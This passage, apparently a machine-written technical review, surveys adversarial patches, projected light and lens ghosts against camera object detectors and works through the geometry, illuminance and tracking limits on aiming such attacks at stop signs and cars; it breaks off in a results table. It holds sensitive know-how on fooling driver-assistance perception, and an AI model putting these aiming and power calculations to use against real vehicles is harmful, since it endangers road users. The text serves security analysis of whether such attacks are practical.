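# Adversarial patches and projected images against camera-based object detection: how precisely they must be aimed and whether they are practical

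## How patches and projected images mislead an object detector

An object detector is a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "person" or "stop sign", and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems, drones and surveillance cameras depend on such models. An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern computed to make a detector err when the pattern appears in the scene. An adversarial projection is a pattern of light computed for the same purpose and cast onto an object or into the camera. A phantom is an ordinary picture of a person or a road sign, projected or displayed so that a system mistakes it for the real thing. Making one requires no such computation. All three change what the camera captures without altering the computer that processes the images.

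*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the general-purpose printed patch, a sticker that, when placed on a table next to a banana, changed an image classifier's answer from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%. A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, which makes it an easier target than a detector. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) extended the attack to detectors with altered stop signs, and *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys and Van Ranst, 2019) used a patterned piece of cardboard to hide a person from a detector. In an early test of projected light, *Projecting Trouble* (Nichols and Jasper, 2018) cut a classifier's confidence in a picture of a horse from 98% to 22% with one spot of colour. Fuller work on projection began with *GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020), which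 sent patterns into camera lenses, and *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2021), which projected them onto a real stop sign.

### From the stop sign to the brake

As a car approaches a stop sign 60 cm across, light reflected from the sign enters the lens of the car's camera. Nearly all of it passes through to the sensor, but a little bounces between the lens elements and lands elsewhere in the image as a ghost, an extra image that is normally too faint to notice.

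The sensor turns the light into pixel values, and exposure control sets how much light it collects. In the trials by Lovisotto and colleagues, one camera shortened its exposure from 33 milliseconds to 9 as the illuminance (the light falling on the sign per unit area) rose from 120 to 600 lux. It also took several frames to produce a stable colour after a projected image appeared. After the sensor records the light, software in the camera adjusts the colours and contrast. This step differs between cameras, which can strongly affect whether an attack works, according to the literature review in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026).

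The image is then resized to fit the detector's input. Lovisotto and colleagues give the example of a chip in Tesla's front cameras that records 1280 by 960 pixels, while YOLOv3, a widely used detector, works on a square of 416 by 416. The width shrinks by a factor of 3.1 and the height by 2.3, so a sign that covered 100 by 100 pixels on the sensor reaches the detector as roughly 33 by 43, with neighbouring colours blended. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, point out that distance has the same effect as resizing, and that both weaken a patch by blurring its fine detail.

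YOLOv2, the model that Eykholt and colleagues attacked, divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 candidates per frame. Each candidate has a confidence that it contains any object and a probability for each of 80 classes. The software multiplies the box confidence by the highest class probability, discards every box whose score falls below a threshold, and removes overlapping duplicates. The chosen threshold varies widely. It was 0.1 for YOLOv2 in Eykholt and colleagues' study, and 0.4 for YOLOv3 and 0.6 for Mask R-CNN (a slower, more robust detector) in the projection trials. A higher threshold makes real objects easier to hide and false ones harder to create.

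The surviving boxes pass to an object tracker, which links detections across frames, and then to the planning and control software that operates the brakes. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes the same sequence for vehicles that also carry lidar and radar. The system may combine data from those sensors with the camera's before it acts.

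An attacker outside the system can change only the scene in front of the lens and the light that enters it. They cannot edit pixels or change thresholds, so they have to predict how the rest of the system will respond.

### Three errors and three routes

The detector can miss an object, give it the wrong class, or report an object that is not there. To hide a stop sign, an attacker must push its score below the threshold in all 1,805 boxes. Eykholt and colleagues found it less reliable to create a false stop sign, although that takes only one box above the threshold. Their altered signs went undetected in about 85% of indoor frames, while their stickers on a wall and a cupboard produced false stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They suspect this is because they computed the stickers for fewer viewing conditions. Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*,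 caused a wrong-class error by placing a printed patch under a traffic light, which made a detector label red as green.

A printed pattern need not cover its target. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues found in *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) that a patch covering about 6% of the picture could suppress the detection of objects elsewhere in it. Brown and colleagues had expected a patch in view of a detector to affect only its own part of the image.

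The second method is to project the pattern onto the object, which requires a line of sight but no contact. A projector can only add light, so it cannot produce black, and Lovisotto and colleagues found that most colours they projected onto the red of a stop sign appeared as shades of red. The attacker therefore has a smaller range of colours than a printer offers, and ambient light reduces it further.

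The third route is to shine the pattern into the lens. A projector aimed at the camera would have to stand in front of the sign to overlay a picture on it directly. Man and colleagues avoided this by using ghosts, which appear away from the light source that causes them. In their measurements, the source and the ghost lay on a line through the centre of the image, and their distances from the centre had a fixed ratio, so an attacker can work out where to put the projector to make a ghost fall on the sign. The camera's exposure control makes the ghost stand out more, because it darkens the rest of the scene in response to the bright projector. A related method, in *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023), puts a small sticker on the lens itself, which requires access to the camera.

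### How a pattern is computed

Computing a pattern is a search by small corrections. The attacker starts from noise or a plain colour, inserts the pattern into a picture of the scene, runs the detector, and calculates how each part of the pattern should change to lower the score for "stop sign". Many rounds later the score is low. Written as an objective, the search looks for the pattern δ that satisfies

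$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T}\Big[\max_{b}\, P_b\big(\text{stop sign} \mid A(\delta, x, t)\big)\Big]$$

where *x* is a background scene, *t* is one set of viewing conditions, *A* is the image that results from placing the pattern in that scene under those conditions, and *P_b* is the score in box *b*. Taking the highest score over all boxes is the choice of Eykholt and colleagues; Lovisotto and colleagues add the scores up instead. Both penalise abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels, which cameras tend to blur. To create an object, or to change its class, the attacker raises the score of the desired class.

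The symbol that matters for aiming is 𝔼, the average over scenes and viewing conditions. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this averaging as expectation over transformation (EOT). Each round draws new random views, sizes and lighting, then adjusts the pattern in a direction that helps on average. A classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle made this way "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. It labelled a baseball "espresso", as intended, in 59 of 100.

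Without the average, the search produces a pattern that depends on one particular arrangement of pixels. A detector like YOLOv2 applies different weights to different grid cells, so a sign that shifts within the frame is processed with different weights, and the first patterns that Eykholt and colleagues computed stopped working once the object moved. In a purely digital test by Pavlitskaya and colleagues, a patch trained at one fixed position had a 95% success rate there and about 18% after a shift of a single pixel. Patches trained at random positions reached 72% to 73.5% wherever they were placed.

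Viewpoint matters less, at least when any wrong answer will do. Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, projected patterns onto objects and photographed them from angles not used to compute the patterns. Patterns computed for one view changed a classifier's answer in 50.7% of cases, and patterns computed for twelve views did so in 82.8%. When the attack had to produce one chosen wrong label, the figures were 10.2% and 38.9%.

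Athalye and colleagues found that making a pattern work under a wider range of conditions with EOT generally requires a stronger, more visible pattern. EOT averages only over the conditions its user includes, so calling a pattern "robust" means little without a list of those conditions. For their stop-sign projections, Lovisotto and colleagues included viewing angles up to 30° either side, rotations up to 5°, signs 25 to 90 pixels in size, and small changes of brightness.

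### What the attacker knows

The search described above is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker needs access to the model's inner workings to calculate the corrections. Without that access, a black-box attacker has two main options, which are to compute the pattern on a different model and hope that it transfers, or to query the target repeatedly and keep whatever lowers the score. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists one query-based method that used up to 110,000 queries and had no physical test. Making that many queries is feasible for someone who owns a copy of the product, but hard to imagine against the camera of a passing car.

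An attack computed for one detector can also fool another, but this transfer is fragile. At 120 lux, a projection that Lovisotto and colleagues computed for YOLOv3 hid the stop sign from YOLOv3 in every frame and from Mask R-CNN in 73.4% of them. At 300 lux, it still hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 96.5% of frames, but from Mask R-CNN in only 3.6%. White-box success is therefore rather weak evidence that an attack will work on an unknown system, and the evidence gets weaker as conditions worsen.

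An attacker can also know some parts of a system better than others. The stronger of the two attackers in Man and colleagues' study knows the classifier completely but treats the camera as a black box, learning its behaviour from another camera of the same type.

### What counts as success

The attack success rate is the share of frames or trials in which the intended error occurs. Studies calculate it in different ways. Eykholt and colleagues divide the number of frames without a detected stop sign by the total number of frames, which gives 202 out of 236 for their indoor poster. Pavlitskaya and colleagues compare the number of objects detected beside the patch with the number detected beside a plain white square of the same size, so that objects the patch merely covers are not counted as successes.

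An attack's reported success rate can include misses that would have happened without the attack. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed printed stop-sign attacks at distances from 45 m down to 4 m. They reported a success rate of 71.2% for the best attack against YOLOv2, calculated as the average miss rate over nine distance bands. But YOLOv2 also failed to detect the unaltered sign beyond 20 m, and the same average for that sign is 66.4%, so most of the apparent success comes from the detector's failure at long range.

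A single average also doesn't show where an attack works. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes reporting an "operational envelope", the set of distances and viewpoints at which a fixed patch succeeds. It found that a patch that works in the view it was computed for often fails outside a narrow region.

Fooling the detector in individual frames does not necessarily change what the car does. When Wang and colleagues fed their measured detection rates into a simulated driving system, the car stopped at the sign in every run, at 25, 30 and 35 mph, because the tracker had registered the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. To make a car run a stop sign, an attack has to make the detector miss the sign in enough consecutive frames on the stretch of road where the braking decision is made.

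### The five parts of aiming

"Aiming" here means more than pointing. It has five parts:

- **Position** is where the pattern falls on the object and in the image. For a projector, the pointing error is the angle between its actual and its correct direction, and the alignment error is the resulting distance on the target between where the pattern lands and where it should land.
- **Apparent size** is the number of pixels the pattern fills, which depends on the camera's distance as much as on the pattern.
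- **Angle** includes both the direction of view and rotation within the image. Brown and colleagues advise readers who print their sticker to keep it within 20° of upright.
- **Brightness** is the pattern's strength against its surroundings. A 2,000-lumen projector puts 2,000 lux on a square metre, by the reckoning of Lovisotto and colleagues, which is ample in an office at 500 lux and nearly invisible on a sunny day at 18,000.
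- **Timing** is whether the pattern is present in the frames that matter. It can be very fine: Gupta and Passerone describe an attack with flickering LEDs that exploits the way many sensors read an image row by row, so that stripes appear in the picture though people see none.

| | Printed on or near the object | Projected onto the object | Shone into the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Attacker, once, at placement | Attacker, for as long as the projector stays aligned | Attacker, but any movement of the camera shifts the ghost |
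| Apparent size | Attacker chooses the print size; the camera's distance does the rest | Attacker sets the size on the object; the camera's distance does the rest | Lens and projector optics, and the distance between them |
| Angle | Attacker sets the orientation; the camera's path sets the view | As for print, plus the projector's own angle to the surface | Attacker and camera together |
| Brightness | Ambient light, which falls on patch and object alike | Attacker's projector against ambient light | Attacker's projector and the camera's exposure control |
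| Timing | Nobody: the patch is always there | Attacker | Attacker, while the beam stays on the lens |

The last column omits a large assumption by Man and colleagues, that the attacker can track the camera and keep the projector aimed at it. A printed patch needs no tracking or aiming once it is up, but it acts on every vehicle that passes. Lovisotto and colleagues chose light partly because an attacker can switch it on for one car and leave no trace afterwards.

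## Calculating how precisely an attack must be aimed

School geometry is enough to estimate how hard an attack is to aim, and so to check whether a claimed result is plausible at its stated distance, speed and light level. The example throughout is a stop sign 0.6 m across carrying a pattern of 25 by 25 coloured cells, the grid that Lovisotto and colleagues used for their projections, so each cell is 24 mm wide.

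### Pointing error

A projector that points in slightly the wrong direction puts its pattern in the wrong place by

$$e \approx d\,\theta$$

where *e* is the alignment error on the sign in metres, *d* is the distance from projector to sign in metres, and *θ* is the pointing error in radians (one radian is about 57.3 degrees). From 2 m away, a pointing error of 0.012 radians, or 0.7 degrees, moves the pattern by one cell. From 13 m, 0.11 degrees does it. If the beam meets the sign at an angle *φ* from the perpendicular, the error grows by a factor of 1/cos *φ*, which adds only 15% at 30 degrees.

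A correctly centred pattern can also be misaligned if it is rotated or the wrong size. Rotating the picture about its centre by 4.6 degrees moves the cells at the edge of the sign, 0.3 m from the centre, by one cell width. Making the picture 8% too large moves them by the same distance. Because a projected picture widens in proportion to distance, moving a projector back 16 cm after aligning it at 2 m makes the picture 8% too large. At 13 m, the same error would take a move of about a metre.

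A projector off to one side also produces a lopsided picture, because one edge of the sign is closer to it than the other. Even after the attacker corrects the overall width, a projector 30 degrees to the side displaces the edge of the pattern by about 22 mm from 2 m away, but by less than 4 mm from 13 m. A more distant projector must therefore be pointed more precisely, but its position matters less.

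Calibration removes most of these fixed errors, leaving mainly drift and vibration. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), a feasibility study, describes the usual method of marking three or four matching points in the camera's and projector's views, then computing a matrix that maps one view onto the other. Lovisotto and colleagues similarly warped their picture to fit the outline of the sign.

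One cell is a calculated scale, not a measured tolerance. A pattern might still work after a shift of two cells or fail after half a cell, depending on whether the detector responds to broad areas of colour or to fine edges. Lovisotto and colleagues' optimisation doesn't settle this, because its random views move the sign and the pattern together, as a change of camera position would, and never shift the pattern relative to the sign.

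### What happens when a pattern is misplaced on purpose

A few studies have measured how often attacks succeed when deliberately misplaced, nearly all using patches rather than projected light. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) computed the outline of a white insulating patch that hides a pedestrian from ordinary and thermal cameras at once. In simulation, the patch succeeded in 73.33% of cases when correctly placed, 64.17% when shifted by 3 pixels and 55.00% when shifted by 5. This decline is much more gradual than the collapse Pavlitskaya and colleagues saw after shifting a patch trained at one fixed position by a single pixel. Wei and colleagues' patch works through its shape and has no fine texture, which probably helps it tolerate misplacement.

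*Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) tested patches worn on the face to defeat face recognition. Shifting the patch by 2 pixels made no difference against one recognition model and reduced the attack's success by 0.72% against another. The method repeatedly shrinks the pattern to half size and enlarges it again, which removes the finest detail, so these patches too are fairly coarse.

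Rotation seems to weaken a patch more when the attacker has not planned for it. In *Patch Attack Invariance* (2021), the better patches computed without any rotation had a success rate close to 100% when upright and 7 m from the camera, but the rate dropped immediately as they turned. The study used 60-degree steps around the full circle, which are too coarse to show the effect of a 4 or 5 degree error.

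An attacker can also choose a location where small placement errors matter less. *Region-Wise Attack* (2019) describes sticking a pattern exactly where the computer put it as "very difficult, if not impossible". Its method shifts the pattern by a few pixels in up to eight directions and looks for the location where the attack still works for the most shifts.

There is less evidence for projected light. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) shone an infrared lamp through a printed film onto traffic signs. People can't see infrared light, but cameras without an infrared filter can detect it. They computed each pattern to tolerate shifts of up to 5 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. If the example sign fills the picture, 5 pixels corresponds to 13 mm on the sign, or a pointing error of 0.4 degrees with the lamp 2 m away, as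 in their setup. They aligned the film by hand once, while watching a live camera feed, and did not adjust it afterwards. The attacks worked, so hand alignment was accurate enough, but nobody knows how much more alignment error they could have tolerated. No published projection trial appears to have moved a pattern off its target by known amounts and recorded the result.

Pixel tolerances are also easy to misread, because the physical distance they represent depends on how large the sign appears in the image. Five pixels is 36 mm on a sign that spans 83 pixels, but 167 mm on one that spans 18.

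### Pixels on the sign

The number of pixels across the sign is

$$n = \frac{f\,W}{D}, \qquad f = \frac{N}{2\tan(\alpha/2)}$$

where *W* is the width of the sign, *D* is its distance from the camera, *f* is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels, *N* is the width of the image in pixels and *α* is the horizontal field of view. A camera with a 1920-pixel image and a 60-degree field of view has a focal length of 1,663 pixels. Shrinking the image to 416 pixels wide for the detector divides every width by 4.6.

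| Camera to sign | Sign width in the full image (pixels) | Sign width after shrinking (pixels) | Pixels per cell after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 166 | 36 | 1.4 |
| 12 m | 83 | 18 | 0.7 |
| 20 m | 50 | 11 | 0.4 |
| 30 m | 33 | 7 | 0.3 |

At 30 m, each pixel in the shrunken image averages the colours of about three and a half cells across, so a row of alternating red and blue cells turns purple. This detail is lost before the detector runs, however accurately the attacker placed it. Each cell needs at least one pixel to stay distinct, which this camera provides only within 8.6 m. The averaging also makes a one-cell misalignment hard to see from 30 m, but little of the pattern that needed aligning remains at that distance.

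The attack may still work beyond 8.6 m. An attacker who averages over many sign sizes, as in expectation over transformation, also optimises the blurred versions, so the search will favour patterns that rely on broad areas of colour. The smallest sign that Lovisotto and colleagues included was 25 pixels across, exactly one pixel per cell.

The software that processes the image before detection affects this distance as much as the lens does. Lovisotto and colleagues cropped their video from 1920 to 1440 pixels wide before shrinking it. With the example camera, that crop alone increases the distance at which each cell covers one pixel from 8.6 m to 11.5 m. Some systems use one model to find the sign and cut it out, and a second to classify the cut-out. If the cut-out comes from the full-resolution image, each cell still covers a pixel at distances up to 40 m. A claimed range therefore means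 little without the size of the image that the attacked model receives.

Larger cells remain visible from farther away, but they give the attacker fewer patterns to choose from. Zimmer and colleagues measured this trade-off in a digital test on signs 32 pixels wide, trying to make various speed limits be misread as the lowest one. Blocks 2 pixels wide succeeded in 88.4% of cases on average, compared with 83.3% for single pixels and 75.5% for blocks 4 pixels wide.

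### Light on the sign

A projector's throw ratio is its distance from the surface divided by the width of the image it casts there. With throw ratio *T*, the image at distance *d* is *d*/*T* wide. If *a* is the ratio of the image's height to its width, its area is *ad*²/*T*², and the illuminance is the projector's output divided by that area:

$$E = \frac{\Phi\,T^{2}}{a\,d^{2}}$$

Here *E* is the illuminance in lux and *Φ* is the projector's output in lumens. Doubling the distance quarters the illuminance. A 12,000-lumen projector with a throw ratio of 3.02 and a 4:3 picture (*a* = 0.75) delivers about 860 lux at 13 m and 216 lux at 26 m. This is the stronger of two long-throw projectors that Lovisotto and colleagues considered. They put its maximum range at about 13 m for 800 lux, the level that had worked in their indoor trials at 120 lux of ambient light.

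At 13 m the projected picture is 4.3 m wide, so only about 2% of the projector's light lands on the sign. A lens with a throw ratio near 22 would put the whole picture on the sign. Lovisotto and colleagues mention that attackers can fit other lenses to cheap projectors to narrow the beam.

How much light is enough depends on the surroundings. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan, in *Optical Adversarial Attack* (2021), write the colour that a camera records at one point of a surface as

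$$g = V\,M(f_p) + b$$

where *f_p* is the colour that the computer sends to the projector, *M* is the projector's own distortion of brightness, *V* describes how the surface reflects and mixes the colours, and *b* is the contribution of the background light. The attacker controls only the first term. As the day brightens, *b* grows and the camera shortens its exposure, which shrinks both terms in the recorded image. To a first approximation, then, what counts is the ratio of projected to ambient light.

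If 800 lux of projected light suffices against 120 lux of ambient light, the ratio is 6.7. On a sunny day at 18,000 lux, the same ratio requires 120,000 lux of projected light on the sign. The 12,000-lumen projector could reach that level only from 1.1 m away, where its picture would be narrower than the sign. Even with a perfect lens that fitted a square picture exactly to the sign, the attacker would need 43,200 lumens. The projector could be farther away at sunset, for which Lovisotto and colleagues give typical values of 400 lux on a clear day and 40 lux on an overcast one. At the same ratio, it would work from about 7 m on the clear day and 23 m on the overcast one.

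All these figures assume a constant ratio, and 6.7 is known to work but is not the minimum. At 300 lux of ambient light, where the ratio was 2.7, the projection still hid the sign from YOLOv3 almost every time. At 600 lux, where the ratio was 1.3, it did so in 17.8% of frames. Taking 2.7 as the requirement lowers the sunny-day figure to 48,000 lux, or about 17,300 lumens with the perfect lens, but that ratio was too low against Mask-RCNN. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but an ordinary projector would be too dim in full sun at any of these values.

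The success rate also doesn't fall steadily as ambient light increases. Zimmer and colleagues simulated a lamp of fixed power under increasing ambient light. Their success rate in making the model misidentify speed limits as the lowest one was 96.1% at 10 lux and 92.5% at 2,000, then fell to 81.4% at 3,000 and 41.1% at 4,000. The formula gives the illuminance, but finding where success starts to drop sharply for a particular model requires a trial.

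### Moving targets

A stop sign stays where it is, so one good alignment lasts until something disturbs the projector. A car has to be followed. Seen from the roadside, the direction to an approaching car changes at the rate

$$\omega = \frac{v\,s}{x^{2}+s^{2}}$$

where *ω* is the angular speed in radians per second, *v* is the car's speed, *s* is the sideways distance from the attacker to the car's path, and *x* is how far the car still has to travel before it draws level. Any delay *τ* between measuring the car's position and moving the beam lets the car travel a further *vτ*. At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.1 s means 1.4 m of travel. While the car is far away most of that movement is towards the attacker and does little harm. The part that carries the car out of the beam is *vτs*/√(*x*² + *s*²).

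| Distance still to travel (*x*) | Angular speed at 50 km/h, *s* = 5 m | Sideways miss after 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.4° per second | 7 cm |
| 30 m | 4.3° per second | 23 cm |
| 10 m | 32° per second | 62 cm |
| 5 m | 80° per second | 98 cm |
| 0 m | 159° per second | 1.4 m |

The last column is for an attacker who aims at where the car was. The attacker can easily correct for a steady delay by aiming ahead. Even if the driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the prediction is off by only 1.5 cm after 0.1 s. Errors in locating the car and in turning the motor remain, and their effect grows with distance. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues aimed lasers at lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They warn that at 100 m, small faults in the optics, the detection and the motor control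 can add up to an aiming error of a few metres. At that distance, an error of one metre corresponds to an angle of 0.57 degrees.

An attacker aiming at a fixed sign does not need to track it. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, in *Invisible Reflections* (2024), give this as a reason for aiming their infrared laser at signs rather than cameras, and they worked from up to 25 m away. At that distance, one cell of the example pattern spans only 0.055 degrees. Their outdoor attack instead used a single spot of light covering 7% to 17% of the sign, which would be 16 to 25 cm across on the example sign. A single spot should need much less accurate aiming than a 25 by 25 grid, but it gives the attacker fewer ways to influence the detector.

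Projecting a pattern onto the body of a moving car is harder because the beam has to follow the car and the picture changes with distance. Between *x* = 30 m and *x* = 10 m, the picture shrinks to 37% of its width and becomes about seven times brighter, unless the attacker continuously adjusts the zoom and power. The side of the car also turns relative to the projector. A printed patch avoids these problems because it is fixed to the car.

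A lens on a moving car has the same angular speed and is a much smaller target, but the attacker can compensate with a wide beam. In *WIP* (2024), an earlier work-in-progress paper on lidar, Suzuki, Sato and colleagues widened each laser beam to 60 cm to allow for vibration and aiming errors. That leaves 30 cm of slack on either side, enough for the 23 cm in the table at 30 m but not for the 62 cm at 10 m, and their system did perform poorly at close range. Doubling a beam's diameter also cuts its intensity to a quarter.

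An attacker who wants the light to appear at a particular place in the image must do more than hit the lens. A ghost, for instance, doesn't move the same way as the sign when a bump in the road tilts the camera. With the example camera, one degree of tilt moves the sign by 29 pixels in the full image, nearly the sign's entire width at 30 m.

### What the formulas leave out

The formulas assume that the camera takes each picture instantly. In fact the shutter stays open for a time *t*, during which a sign at sideways distance *s* from the camera smears by about *vst*/*x*, measured on the sign. Lovisotto and colleagues' camera used exposures of 33 milliseconds in dim light and 9 milliseconds in brighter light. For a car doing 50 km/h, 12 m short of a sign that stands 5 m to the side, these would smear the pattern by 19 cm (eight cells) and 5 cm (two cells). Dim light helps a projector, but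 it also tends to lengthen exposures, which blurs fine patterns. A car's camera may well use shorter exposures. In their road test, Lovisotto and colleagues drove at 10 to 15 km/h and filmed at 240 frames per second, which limits each exposure to about 4 milliseconds, so blur was unlikely to interfere.

Occasionally an attack needs a long exposure. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) mounted a spinning bar of infrared LEDs in front of a traffic sign. The bar draws its pattern as it turns, so the camera records the whole pattern only if the exposure lasts at least one turn. The bar must therefore turn at least 30 times a second for an exposure of 33 milliseconds, and 111 times a second for 9 milliseconds. For typical cameras and reasonable rotation speeds, this restricts the attack to dawn or night. The device needs no aiming once it is in place, but its success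 depends on the exposure control of a camera the attacker has never seen.

In the pointing formula, vibration is an error that changes from frame to frame, so calibration can't remove it. At 13 m, a wobble of 0.1 degrees moves the pattern by about one cell. The formulas also assume a flat surface. If part of the target stands out by a height *h* and the projector is at an angle *φ* to the side, the pattern there shifts by *h* tan *φ*, which is 23 mm for a 4 cm bulge at 30 degrees. Traffic signs are easier targets because they are flat. Lovisotto and colleagues note that an attacker would have to model the distortion for any curved object.

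The calculation also omits focus. A projected image is sharp at one distance, and Gnanasambandam and colleagues list defocus and diffraction (the spreading of light as it passes through an opening) among the limits their model does not cover. They also found that some surfaces are hard to alter by projection, almost regardless of aim. A bright red shirt is difficult because its red is already too strong, and an apple is difficult because it reflects the light.

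## Printed patches in simulation and controlled trials

An attacker aims a printed patch once, when putting it up. After that, its apparent size, angle and lighting change as the camera moves. It is fairly easy to make a patch that works from one spot but harder to make one that keeps working as the camera moves, and in 2017 some researchers doubted that anyone could.

### The dispute of 2017

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that distance alone makes such patterns nearly harmless to a moving car. Because a camera has a fixed resolution, a pattern that misleads a detector at one distance fails at others. A car's distance from a stop sign changes as it approaches, so software that takes a majority vote over recent frames would still detect the sign despite errors in a few of them.

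Lu and colleagues altered photographs of stop signs with three standard digital attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. At those distances, an A4 print looks about as large as a real sign a few metres away. From 0.5 m, the best of the three attacks on the detector cut the detection rate from 65% to 29%. From 1.5 m, the detector found 27% of those altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. The team also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times. The detector mislabelled one sign as a sports ball in two frames, which the team attributed to low resolution rather than to the pattern.

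This was weak evidence for such a confident title. When a detector finds only 28% of unaltered signs, an attack can't lower detection by much. The attacks tried to suppress the detector's entire output instead of the stop-sign score, which Lu and colleagues admit may have weakened them. Lu and colleagues also computed every pattern for a single view and ran only one small test of angle. Their data suggest that range depends on the pattern. A coarser pattern, computed against a sign classifier, cut detection from 67% to 47% at 0.5 m but from 30% to 7% at 1.5 m.

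They ended by asking whether anyone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions. Expectation over transformation, published the same year, produced such patterns for classifiers. Evtimov and colleagues made altered stop signs that fooled a classifier, but they cropped each image to the sign before classifying it. Lu's group replied in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), which showed that two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still recognised those signs. A detector must find the sign and cannot place its box very accurately. A pattern therefore has to keep working despite shifts within the box as well as changes of scale, angle and lighting, and Lu's group concluded that there was no evidence that such patterns exist.

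New work soon disproved the claim that no pattern survives a change of view. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* appeared in December 2017, followed by *ShapeShifter* (2018) and the stop signs that Eykholt and colleagues hid from YOLOv2. None of these patterns was subtle. A person would probably notice the ones in *ShapeShifter* but still recognize the stop sign. Every pattern may still have a limited range, but checking this takes many more signs and viewpoints than anyone used in 2017.

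### Patches on thousands of real signs

Physical trials usually involve too few signs for statistical analysis, while simple simulations paste a flat, evenly lit square into a picture. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) used an approach between the two, inserting simulated patches into 8,433 street photographs containing 14,651 real traffic signs.

For each sign, their software traces the outline, fits a polygon or an ellipse to it, and picks four reference points. These points determine the perspective from which the camera saw the sign, and the software distorts the patch to match. (A triangular sign provides only three points, which gives a cruder fit.) To match the lighting, the software replaces each colour value *P* in the patch with

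$$P' = \alpha P + \beta$$

where *β* is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign and *α* is the gap between the 20th and 80th percentiles. A sign in shade has a small *α*, so the patch on it comes out dull and low in contrast. The team checked every fit by eye and corrected the bad ones.

They also tested the method by photographing 11 signs with and without a printed patch, in four scenes with different lighting. They then compared the real patch with a simulated one in each of the 44 pairs. The simulated colours were off by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using full perspective, instead of only shifting and scaling the patch, reduced the error in its corner positions by about a third.

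The attacker in this benchmark knows the detector and uses one patch for each type of sign, computed from five photographs. The table gives the share of signs that three undefended detectors missed.

| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| 25 × 25 cm | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| 25 × 51 cm | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two of 25 × 51 cm | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

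On a stop sign 91 cm (36 inches) across, the smallest patch covers about 9% of the surface and the large pair about 37%. The smallest patch adds only 11 to 18 percentage points to the miss rate. Even with the large pair, which is conspicuous, between a quarter and a half of the signs are still detected. Hingun and colleagues point out that Eykholt and colleagues' stickers were close to the large pair in size, which helps explain their high success rate.

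Simpler simulations make the attack look much more effective. On a version of the benchmark that sorts signs into 11 groups by shape and size, the smallest patch succeeded on 28% to 39% of the real signs, depending on the detector. On clean drawings of the signs pasted onto background photographs, it succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. Lighting explains much of the gap. Removing the lighting step raised the success rate by 23 percentage points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN, while simplifying the perspective had a smaller effect. A patch pasted in at full contrast is a stronger signal than a real camera would usually record. The attacker can't easily compensate for this, since adding random colour changes while computing the patch raised Faster R-CNN's miss rate by less than one percentage point.

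The benchmark also tested detectors trained on images containing patches, a defence called adversarial training. With the large pair, the miss rate fell to 13.9% for Faster R-CNN and 3.6% for DINO but was still 57.7% for YOLOF. The trained DINO did better with patches than without them, and Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had learned to recognise some of the patches.

Some of these choices favour the defender. The team acknowledges, for example, that an attacker with more than five photographs might do better. The software always puts the patch exactly where it belongs, which favours the attacker. The photographs don't show each sign's real size, so the simulated patch may be too large or too small. Each photograph shows its sign from only one position, so the benchmark can't measure how long a single patch keeps working as a car approaches.

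### One patch seen from many positions

Yuan and Zhang designed AdvScene to fill that gap. They photograph a real scene from many positions and build a three-dimensional model of it out of small, soft-edged blobs of colour, a technique called Gaussian splatting. They compute a patch for one chosen view, attach it to the surface of the object in the model, and then move a virtual camera while keeping the patch the same. For each scene they vary nine properties of the view, such as distance, direction and tilt, one at a time. Each property is varied in 91 steps, with three slightly different versions of each step, which gives 2,457 pictures.

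To test the model, the researchers printed patches, stuck them on seven objects (three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder) and took about 305 photographs of each. The patches were meant to make an image classifier give one chosen wrong answer. The table compares the success rate in these photographs with the rates predicted by the usual method, which pastes a distorted patch onto the picture, and by the reconstructed scene.

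| Distance | Angle from the front | Real photographs | Pasted patch | Reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
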